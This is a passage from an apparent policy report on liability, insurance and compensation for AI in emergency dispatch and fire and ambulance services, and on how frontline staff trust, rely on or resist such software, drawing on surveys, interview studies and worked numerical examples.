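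### What would carry over to dispatch and firefighting

The British scheme would apply fairly easily to a self-driving fire engine. Section 144 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* exempts many fire, police and ambulance vehicles from compulsory insurance, but the 2018 Act makes the owner pay in place of an insurer. A fire authority would therefore be strictly liable for an accident its uninsured engine caused while driving itself. The exemption covers vehicles "being driven under the owner's control", and a court might have to decide whether that includes an engine that nobody is driving. If not, the authority would have to buy insurance.

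Dispatch software is much harder to fit into the scheme. No British regulator authorises it to act alone in specified circumstances or registers a company as responsible for it. A legislature could create such a system, perhaps by requiring the software to perform at least as well as a careful and competent dispatcher. Someone would then have to measure how often such dispatchers make mistakes, using enough calls to cover both rare and common emergencies.

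Proving the cause would also be harder. When a car hits a cyclist, the cause of a broken leg is usually clear. The Tacoma father had chest pain before the software did anything, so an insurer would want to know how much harm the delay added. If it had to pay whenever a patient got worse after a slow response, it would be paying more for harm caused by illness than for harm caused by AI.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". Even the vehicle scheme may not cover harm from help that arrives late. If a driverless taxi blocked an ambulance and a patient died at home, the delay might not count as an "accident", and the patient would probably not count as a road user.

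The protection for the user-in-charge would transfer best, and a dispatch centre could adopt something like it without new legislation. The centre could promise not to discipline a dispatcher for the AI's mistake unless the dispatcher had ignored a clear warning that left enough time to act, or had switched off a safeguard.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Weil and six colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Three of the seven work for a Japanese insurance group, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but it would clearly help victims because an insurer would have the money to pay even if a small vendor had gone bankrupt. Htin adds that insurers see patterns of failure across many firms and can charge less to those that take precautions.

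Compulsory insurance alone would not help the Tacoma family, because a liability policy pays only when the law makes the policyholder liable. If the city were immune or had not been careless, its insurer would owe nothing. Britain combines compulsory insurance with a rule that makes the insurer pay regardless of fault.

The price of insurance would also be uncertain, because England has only ten main ambulance trusts, whereas motor insurers learn from millions of vehicles. Those trusts already pool the cost of negligence claims through a National Health Service scheme, which could take on the insurer's role. For disasters too large to insure, Weil and colleagues propose wider use of punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm. These would mostly affect vendors, because American law rarely allows punitive damages against public bodies.

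A public fund could pay even when nobody was liable. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a combined vaccine that protected against whooping cough drove two of its three American makers from the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress created a compensation programme in 1986 and later taxed each dose to pay for it. Families do not have to prove fault, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time.

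This is fairly good evidence that liability can drive out a useful product, and the fund probably helped keep manufacturers in the market. But the Court decided in *Bruesewitz* that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. A fund also helps only if it pays claims, and a separate American programme for injuries from covid vaccines and treatments has compensated a tiny share of more than 13,000.

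A fund for emergency AI could use similar presumptions. For example, if software diverted an ambulance from someone with chest pain whose heart stopped before another crew arrived, the fund might presume that the diversion caused the harm. Vendors could pay a levy on each call, with a higher rate for software that makes more serious mistakes, so that they still have a reason to improve it.

### Lifting immunity when AI acts alone

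A legislature could remove public bodies' immunity for harm that results from letting AI act without approval. A victim's family would still have to prove carelessness, such as a failure to test an update. In a state like California, the law would also have to let them sue the public body without identifying a careless employee. Limited exceptions of this kind already exist; California, for example, makes public bodies liable when their employees drive carelessly at work.

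A simple waiver could encourage a city to keep somebody clicking "approve" merely to preserve its immunity. The waiver should therefore also apply when the person approving lacks the time, information or power to refuse.

Cities may object that lawsuits would make them give up tools that save lives. The vaccine and implant cases show that this risk is real, although both involve manufacturers, and a city cannot stop providing ambulances. Some evidence suggests that liability can instead encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of healthcare providers were associated with less patenting of medical devices. One plausible reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment. However, patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, and the study does not show that patients suffered more injuries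 under these laws.

American law on medical devices suggests a compromise, in which protection from liability depends on how strictly a regulator has reviewed the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state claims over devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review. Devices that reach the market because they resemble older ones generally do not get that protection. Emergency services, by contrast, can have immunity for software that no regulator has examined.

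A state could let a 911 centre keep its immunity for an autonomous system only if an independent body had tested the software and the centre published its errors. A centre that skipped the tests would face ordinary negligence claims, perhaps with a cap on damages high enough to pay for lifelong care. In the Tacoma case, this rule would give the city a reason to test carefully, but if the tests had missed a rare mistake, the father would still need a fund or an insurer that pays without proof of fault.

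## Whether frontline staff trust AI, and how that shapes its use

Whether dispatchers follow the advice of AI software depends partly on how much they trust it. If they ignore it, a city can gain nothing from the software, even after testing it carefully, insuring against its mistakes and publishing its errors. Dispatchers can also follow poor software on every call. The people who buy AI for emergency services often see it differently from the people who have to work with it.

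### Trust in the software and trust in the employer

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt them. Reliance is behaviour. A dispatcher relies on call-ranking software by acting on its rankings, whatever they think of it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, rules and habit matter too. A dispatcher with six callers waiting may accept rankings they privately doubt, and a paramedic may never open a diagnostic app they think highly of because typing in gloves takes too long.

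Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. If the software recognises cardiac arrests well but strokes badly, a dispatcher with calibrated trust relies on it for cardiac arrests and checks it closely for strokes. A dispatcher who trusts it equally on both will rely on it too little for cardiac arrests or too much for strokes.

Institutional trust is staff confidence that their organisation will choose, check and use a system properly and treat them fairly when it fails. A dispatcher may trust the software but not the managers who read its logs. If the logs record every time the dispatcher overrides the software, they might follow advice they disagree with, or avoid the software whenever they can. Conversely, a new recruit who trusts the chief may rely on a tool that nobody in the department has tested.

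Trust between colleagues can also affect whether an AI tool is useful. *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, an interview study of ambulance staff in Norway and Sweden, concerns a possible AI tool for recognising strokes. Several participants said that hospital doctors did not believe ambulance crews. One described a patient whose right side had been paralysed for 13 years and who was now confused, with a mouth drooping on the left. The neurologist doubted the crew's account and agreed to see the patient only after a long discussion. By the next day the patient's left side was completely paralysed. Participants thought everyone from the ambulance to the hospital would need to know about the tool, since a crew could trust it fully and still fail to persuade the doctor.

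### What fire chiefs and emergency managers report

The Center for Public Safety Excellence, an American non-profit that runs an accreditation programme for fire departments, asked chief officers and other leaders of accredited departments whether they were comfortable with AI and what their departments used it for. FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights* reports that 59 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI and 18 per cent were uncomfortable.

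| Use of AI | Respondents, out of 156 |
|---|---|
| Proofreading and revising documents | More than two-thirds |
| Reports after an incident | 24 |
| Predicting and assessing fire risk | 20 |
| Fire simulations for training | 16 |
| Early detection of wildfires | 13 |
| Incident command and strategy | 5 |
| Keeping track of crews at a fire | 3 |

Comfort with AI is therefore weak evidence of willingness to use it in command. About 92 of the leaders were comfortable, and at most five of them used it for incident command and strategy. Henderson suspects that people answered with different tools in mind. The comfortable ones may have been thinking of a particular product they use routinely, and many of the uncomfortable ones may have used very little AI. If so, the 59 per cent figure mostly measures comfort with tools that tidy up documents.

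Plans follow the same pattern. About 47 per cent of respondents intended to adopt AI in operations, but most of them described work done before an incident, such as assessing risks or deciding where to put fire stations. Fewer mentioned AI that would run while crews were at a fire.

These figures come from leaders of departments that sought accreditation. Such departments may be better organised than most, and leaders interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The researchers gathered the answers in July 2025, according to a press release on FireRescue1, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

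The emergency managers whom Greenberg and Anderson consulted for Aspen Digital were both hopeful and wary about AI. They doubted that current models are accurate enough or protect private information well enough. Most had little fear of losing their jobs, because their offices have so few staff. Some worried about falling behind and being unable to understand or challenge what companies and residents do based on AI. The 49 participants included researchers and heads of non-profit organisations as well as public officials, so their views are a guide to what planners and buyers think, but only a rough guide to what call-takers think.

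Senior officers can be sceptical for good technical reasons. Fire Fighting in Canada (2025) quotes Steve Dongworth, Calgary's fire chief, on research into predicting flashover, the moment when almost everything in a burning room ignites at once. He pointed out that a predictor needs data from flashovers, which nobody survives, and that it is hard to know whether such a tool has reliable data.

### What crews report

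In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services across the United States. Nineteen described using AI for learning and related tasks, such as inventing practice patients for trainees or summarising information. Six used it for work tasks such as writing reports or reading up on a topic. A few used specialised tools to search the medical literature, sometimes while treating a patient, but the researchers found that AI was rarely used in the field.

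When discussing future tools, 19 of the 25 clinicians worried about accuracy and invented answers, and 15 about extra mental effort or distraction. Eleven feared losing professional autonomy. One paramedic said that if AI did the thinking, "we're just bodies that move other bodies around". Nine raised liability, and nine feared that staff, especially inexperienced ones, would depend on the AI and lose their skills. Most of these answers concern tools the clinicians had never used on a patient, so they are good evidence of the concerns an ambulance service will hear when it proposes such a tool, but weaker evidence of how crews will behave once they have it.

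Firefighters in Philadelphia gave similar answers earlier. *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department* (Richio, 2024) reports interviews with 12 members of various ranks about AI that would advise an incident commander. More than 70 per cent named the department's culture as an obstacle, and one called it "technology-resistant". Yet about 80 per cent also saw great value in better information, such as the condition of a building or the position of each firefighter. One said that making decisions with limited information, sometimes in zero visibility, was the job's most serious challenge. With 12 people, each person accounts for about eight percentage points, so the percentages add little precision. The interviews also predate most of today's AI tools.

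*Resilient Systems (2026)* draws on 17 interviews in northern Virginia. The interviewees included five people from Fairfax's fire department, three police officers or staff, and two people from the 911 centre. They described a chatbot for routine calls as a relief for tired dispatchers, and one official thought AI might deploy crews after a tornado faster than human commanders could. They were less comfortable with AI advice that contradicted their own experience. One said, "we're eager, but we also have reservations". The researchers first contacted department heads, who could volunteer and pass on the invitation, so the staff who took part may be more positive about AI than their colleagues. The study also mostly does not separate leaders' answers from those of crews.

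Chiefs and crews both worry about accuracy, but they seem to differ over how much it matters if a tool stops working. Greenberg and Anderson asked experts which criteria matter most in choosing an AI product, and ranked 14 by how often people named them. Performance came first, cost second, and reliability, which included whether the agency could carry on if the technology went down, twelfth. One of the ambulance clinicians said that after a single lost connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". Seven of the 25 raised reliability in some form. None of these studies put the same questions to the leaders and crews of one department, so the difference may partly reflect the questions asked.

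### A threshold for trusting a robot

*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of emergency workers about robots that label what they see, for example by marking a shape as a victim or a container as hazardous. On average, respondents wanted the labels to be 74.6 per cent accurate before they would trust them and 67.8 per cent accurate before they would find them useful. The lower figure for usefulness suggests that they would make some use of information they did not fully trust, which is sensible if they can check it.

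The researchers used their own contacts to reach 22 people in eight countries, most of whom liked robots. Twenty gave a figure for the accuracy they would require. The other two may have given better answers. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was. The other said the requirement depends on the occasion, and that the robot should do better than human senses.

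Suppose a robot searches 200 rooms after an earthquake. Eight of them contain a person, and the robot labels both occupied and empty rooms correctly 75 per cent of the time. It finds six people and misses two. It also wrongly reports a person in 48 of the 192 empty rooms, so only six of its 54 reports of a person are right, or one in nine. Of the 146 rooms it calls empty, 144 are empty, or nearly 99 per cent.

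A crew that trusted every label at 75 per cent would trust reports of a person far too much and reports of empty rooms far too little. Calibrated trust alone does not determine what the crew should do. They should probably still search all 54 rooms, because a wasted search takes minutes and a missed person may die. They might go back to the "empty" rooms later for the same reason. Staff need the error rate for each kind of answer, which a single accuracy figure in a sales brochure does not give.

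### Why paperwork came first

AI in emergency services began in office work and has spread towards the front line. The fire service scan shows this clearly, and the ambulance interviews are consistent with it. Trust is one plausible reason. More than 60 per cent of the Philadelphia firefighters wanted the department to start with non-critical tasks and move on only if the tools proved useful, and several warned that if it rushed, "trust will be lost easily".

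Factors other than trust could also explain the order of adoption. Henderson points out that writing tools are easy to get and often free, and that users can throw away a bad draft. Prediction from past incidents is also easier than analysis during a fire, because the department already has the data. Even a fire chief who trusted AI completely would find more products for editing a policy than for commanding a fire with no signal. The order of adoption is well supported, but nobody has shown how much of it trust explains.

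Using AI for paperwork also carries risks. Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service*, by Kevin Sofen, describes an ambulance service whose software ticked the box for breathing trouble before anyone had reached the patient, using only what the dispatcher had entered. Medics began to accept the entries because it saved time. Six months later, the medical director noticed that the records looked complete but no longer matched what was happening to patients. Sofen, who has spent 14 years at a company that supplies fire equipment, offers this as an anecdote and does not name the department. It is still a believable example of staff coming to rely on a tool without anyone having decided that it was reliable enough.

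Courts and inquiries may later depend on such records. Varone (2026), in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers*, warns that when software writes part of an incident report, people will ask whether the report reflects the responder's memory or an algorithm's reconstruction. This could matter after a death like Pamela Hogan's.

### Personal accounts

Some staff use AI that their employer has never approved. Emergency managers told Greenberg and Anderson that they or their staff use language models through personal accounts. The managers who did this themselves said they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand where the data went. Managers in organisations without an approved model worried about what their teams were doing with AI, and especially that less experienced staff would miss errors and base recommendations on them.

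Sofen describes an ambulance division that used a free documentation tool for months before the department's administrators knew about it. Nobody had checked the contract or where the tool stored its data. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 658 American emergency doctors, 31 per cent of whom used AI tools that their institution had not provided. The respondents were only 2 per cent of their professional body's members, and doctors keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. These studies include no comparable figure for dispatchers, firefighters or ambulance crews, so the extent of such use in emergency services is unknown.

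Providing AI tools may not stop staff from using personal accounts, although the usual explanation for the habit is that their employer offers nothing. In the fire service scan, a majority of respondents said they already used AI, while 40 per cent said their local authority gave them access to AI tools, so at least some must have been using tools the authority had not supplied. But more than half of the emergency doctors worked in practices that had some AI built in. The tools an employer provides may not cover every task. Software for reading X-rays, for example, does not help a doctor draft a letter.

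People who use unapproved tools trust them enough to rely on them. They may trust their employer less, or may not have thought to ask permission. Either way, the department cannot learn from the tools' mistakes, because a paramedic who broke the rules by using a chatbot has good reason not to report that it got a drug dose wrong.

### Cameras, logs and discipline

One department that Sofen worked with put cameras and analytics on its fire engines to produce better training material. Within weeks, crews assumed that managers were reviewing every call for disciplinary purposes. Sofen thinks the technology amplified existing fears, and that firefighters who feel watched either game a system or avoid it.

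Crews seem likely to resist tools that look like surveillance, but the published evidence for this is weaker than the claim's prominence suggests, and the support is largely anecdotal. Only two of the 25 ambulance clinicians interviewed raised surveillance or micromanagement, far fewer than worried about accuracy. However, the interviewers mostly discussed tools that help clinicians, and the answers might have been different if they had asked about software that scores performance.

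Crews do not seem to object to monitoring itself. The Philadelphia firefighters wanted a live view of where each member was inside a building, and several welcomed sensors that could warn them of danger they had not noticed themselves. But the same position data could show managers which firefighters had hung back from the fire. Their acceptance probably depends on whether they trust the department to use the data to find them rather than to discipline them.

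Accountability for AI requires a log of its use. A family needs one to prove what went wrong, and a department needs one to learn how often its staff catch errors. Page, Wolfberg & Wirth's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI* (2026), a set of slides for ambulance services, recommends that documentation tools record every suggestion and whether the user accepted or edited it. But a manager could use the same record to rank paramedics by how often they disagree with the software. A department can hardly do without the log, but it can decide in advance who may read it and for what purpose.

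### Mistakes that people notice

Staff in several of these studies predict that their colleagues will stop using a tool if it fails early. The best evidence that they may be right comes from outside emergency work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, for example to predict how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The participants were not emergency workers making decisions in an emergency, so whether a crew would give up on a tool after one failure, and for how long, remains conjecture.

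This effect seems to have a limit. At the ambulance service with the pre-filled records, medics kept using the software through six months of repeated errors, because the errors were easy to miss and caused them no trouble, whereas a lost connection is obvious at once. Trust may therefore depend more on the failures that staff notice and find annoying than on those that do the most harm.

Dispatchers may never find out what happened to a caller, as in Seattle, which makes it particularly hard for them to judge whether the AI's advice was right. False alarms, which were common in the Copenhagen trial, are easier to see. Monthly reports from the dispatch centre on which advice had proved right or wrong would give staff a better basis for trust than their own experience can.

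### Advice and blame

When staff do not know who will take the blame for a mistake, they may ignore AI advice to protect themselves or follow it for the same reason. Simple reasoning shows how both could happen. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, F the blame for following wrong advice and G the blame for ignoring right advice. A dispatcher who cared only about blame would follow the advice when

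p × F < (1 − p) × G

Suppose a centre's software is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and ignoring good advice brings three times as much blame as following bad advice. With F set at 1 and G at 3, the left side is 0.4 and the right side 1.8, so the dispatcher follows the software even though it is often wrong. In another centre the software is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but following bad advice brings 30 times as much blame as ignoring good advice. With F at 30 and G at 1, the left side is 1.5 and the right side 0.95, so the dispatcher ignores software that is usually right. If nobody has explained the rules on blame, two dispatchers in the same room may guess differently, and one may follow advice that the other ignores.

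Real dispatchers also care about the caller. The studies found evidence that staff fear blame, but none measured whether that fear changes what they do. One ambulance clinician complained to Hou and colleagues that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". The Dutch fire staff feared blame both for following the software and for ignoring it.

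Employers and their lawyers can unintentionally increase staff's fear of being blamed. The law firm Page, Wolfberg & Wirth tells ambulance services in its slides that the clinician stays fully accountable for a record's accuracy, however much of it the AI wrote. This is reasonable for a patient record, since the clinician was there and can correct it. But the same rule would create a moral crumple zone if it were applied to a dispatcher who has ten seconds to judge a prompt. For many American public employees, discipline is a bigger risk than a lawsuit.

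### What organisations can do

Greenberg and Anderson suggest that emergency offices try AI during exercises or through shadow testing, in which the tool runs alongside staff with no live consequences. Such trials build calibrated trust among staff only if staff see the results too, ideally broken down by type of call. The Philadelphia firefighters wanted users to practise with a tool on realistic scenarios, including real incidents. A good trial would also deliberately cut the tool's connection, since crews will eventually lose it in the field and may judge the tool by that failure.

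There is little evidence on how AI trials affect trust. At a San Francisco roundtable described by the National Policing Institute, participants who had deployed AI were more confident in it. But enthusiasts are more likely to deploy AI, and departments whose trials failed may not attend such events.

Telling crews how AI data will be used is easier than running a trial. Sofen advises departments to state in writing what they will use the data for, to let crews see whatever managers see, and to choose between coaching and enforcement instead of using one system for both. Sofen would allow discipline only under a policy that everyone had agreed to beforehand. The Philadelphia firefighters likewise wanted every rank involved from the start, and one wanted their union, Local 22, to take part. These proposals are sensible because they address the fears crews describe, but no department appears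 to have compared stations with and without such an agreement. Departments also have to keep their promises. If a chief uses a "training only" recording to suspend a firefighter, crews are unlikely to believe any later promise.

Training on AI is still sparse. Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues write in *The fire service needs an AI competency framework* that some departments show staff a chatbot, perhaps with a short class on phrasing requests, while others avoid AI altogether. They propose defining what frequent users, technical specialists, senior leaders and members in general should know and be able to do. They also want training to shape attitudes, including scepticism towards polished answers that may be false. The framework's effect on trust or errors is untested. The Virginia emergency managers plan to train a few people first and have them teach the rest, which is quick but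 will also pass on whatever the first group misunderstood.

In a trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI still scored much worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors, which is a reason not to expect too much from a course. Practice at catching mistakes may help more. Sofen recommends putting two or three obvious errors into AI-generated reports while a tool is being introduced and seeing whether anyone notices. A software developer Sofen knows already does this, and most users miss the errors. A department should tell staff that such tests will happen and keep the results out of personnel files, or the tests will look like the trap that crews suspect. It must also remove the planted errors before a report becomes a record.

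The right to refuse advice without penalty, which Seattle's fire department says its dispatchers have, most directly addresses blame. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) suggests that it may also make people more willing to use a system. Participants in its experiment chose an imperfect forecasting model much more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even only slightly. This effect is welcome when the tool is good, but a small and mostly symbolic power to intervene could also make staff comfortable with software they ought to reject.

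A department also needs to learn from refusals, and Sofen advises recording why crews override a recommendation. To avoid penalising refusal, the department could ask for a reason in a small random sample of both refusals and approvals, and have someone other than the dispatcher's supervisor read the answers.

### Written policy

Only 14 per cent of respondents in the fire service scan came from departments with a formal policy on AI. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, based on a survey of 1,975 people in police, corrections, dispatch, fire and ambulance work, also found agencies adopting AI without consistent policies or training. PowerDMS sells software for managing policies, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of them, but the fire service scan, which is independent, also found a shortage.

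Greenberg and Anderson recommend issuing a policy, even an interim one. Judging by the problems staff describe, a useful first version could be short. It would name an approved tool for ordinary writing, forbid entering patients' or victims' details into any other tool, and list the decisions that AI may not make alone. It would also state who may read the logs and what happens to staff who follow or refuse AI advice in good faith. Sofen would have a small group keep the policy current. The group would include the chief, a union representative and people from technology, training and operations. It would meet every three months and approve tools before staff use them.

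A ban is easier to write but probably works less well. If a county forbids chatbots and offers no alternative, an emergency manager who works alone and drafts plans at night still has to finish them, and may keep using a personal account but stop mentioning it. This is a guess, but it fits what the workshop participants said about unofficial use.

Outside guidance can save departments some of this work. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has also published *Artificial Intelligence in the Fire Service* (Sampl, Smith and colleagues, 2025), in which firefighters, manufacturers and researchers set out what to consider before building AI into firefighters' electronic safety equipment. This guidance can help a department ask vendors better questions, but crews cannot learn from it whether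 their own managers will treat them fairly.

### When distrust is the right response

Much of this literature treats mistrust as an obstacle. Greenberg and Anderson list "fear and mistrust" among the barriers to adoption and suggest, as one remedy, that leaders deliberately build trust. The Philadelphia study is largely about how to win firefighters over. An objector would say that if a system is unreliable, staff who distrust it are protecting the public, and persuading them to trust it would do harm.

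The objection is correct as far as it goes, but whether persuading staff to follow software improves decisions depends on how accurate the software is. In a hypothetical dispatch centre, staff judge 85 per cent of calls correctly on their own and follow software on a random half of calls. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the centre gets 90 per cent of calls right, and persuading staff to follow it on nine calls in ten raises that to 94 per cent. If the software is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same persuasion lowers the centre's accuracy from 77.5 to 71.5 per cent.

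Even the poor software may be useful. Its 70 per cent accuracy could be an average of 95 per cent on half of the calls and 45 per cent on the rest. Dispatchers who followed it only on the first half, and used their own judgement on the others, would get 90 per cent of calls right, better than they or the software could do alone. This is the practical case for calibrated trust, which requires the department to find out which calls the software handles well and to tell staff about its weaknesses as openly as its strengths.

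Defenders of trust-building can fairly reply that unjustified distrust also leads to deaths. A crew that refuses a good tool because an older one failed may miss a cardiac arrest that the new tool would have detected, and nobody will trace the death to the refusal. Greenberg and Anderson's other remedies include pilots before full use and human checks of the output, and these would help to justify any trust that leaders built. One jurisdiction they describe has an experienced planner validate everything its language model writes about emergency plans. But the number of staff who use a tool is a poor measure of success, because good marketing raises it as much as good evidence does.

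Henderson says that once people in the fire service see the value of a tool, "they're all in". That enthusiasm helps when the tool is good, but it could also lead a department to stop checking the tool's output. Sofen similarly predicts that in five years crews may trust AI too much.

Staff should judge whether their department deserves trust, just as they would judge a tool. They should trust a department that checks its software, admits errors and treats them fairly, but not one that does none of these things. A chief who withdraws a failing system after crews complain may lose the money spent on it, but gives the crews a reason to believe the department the next time it says a tool works.
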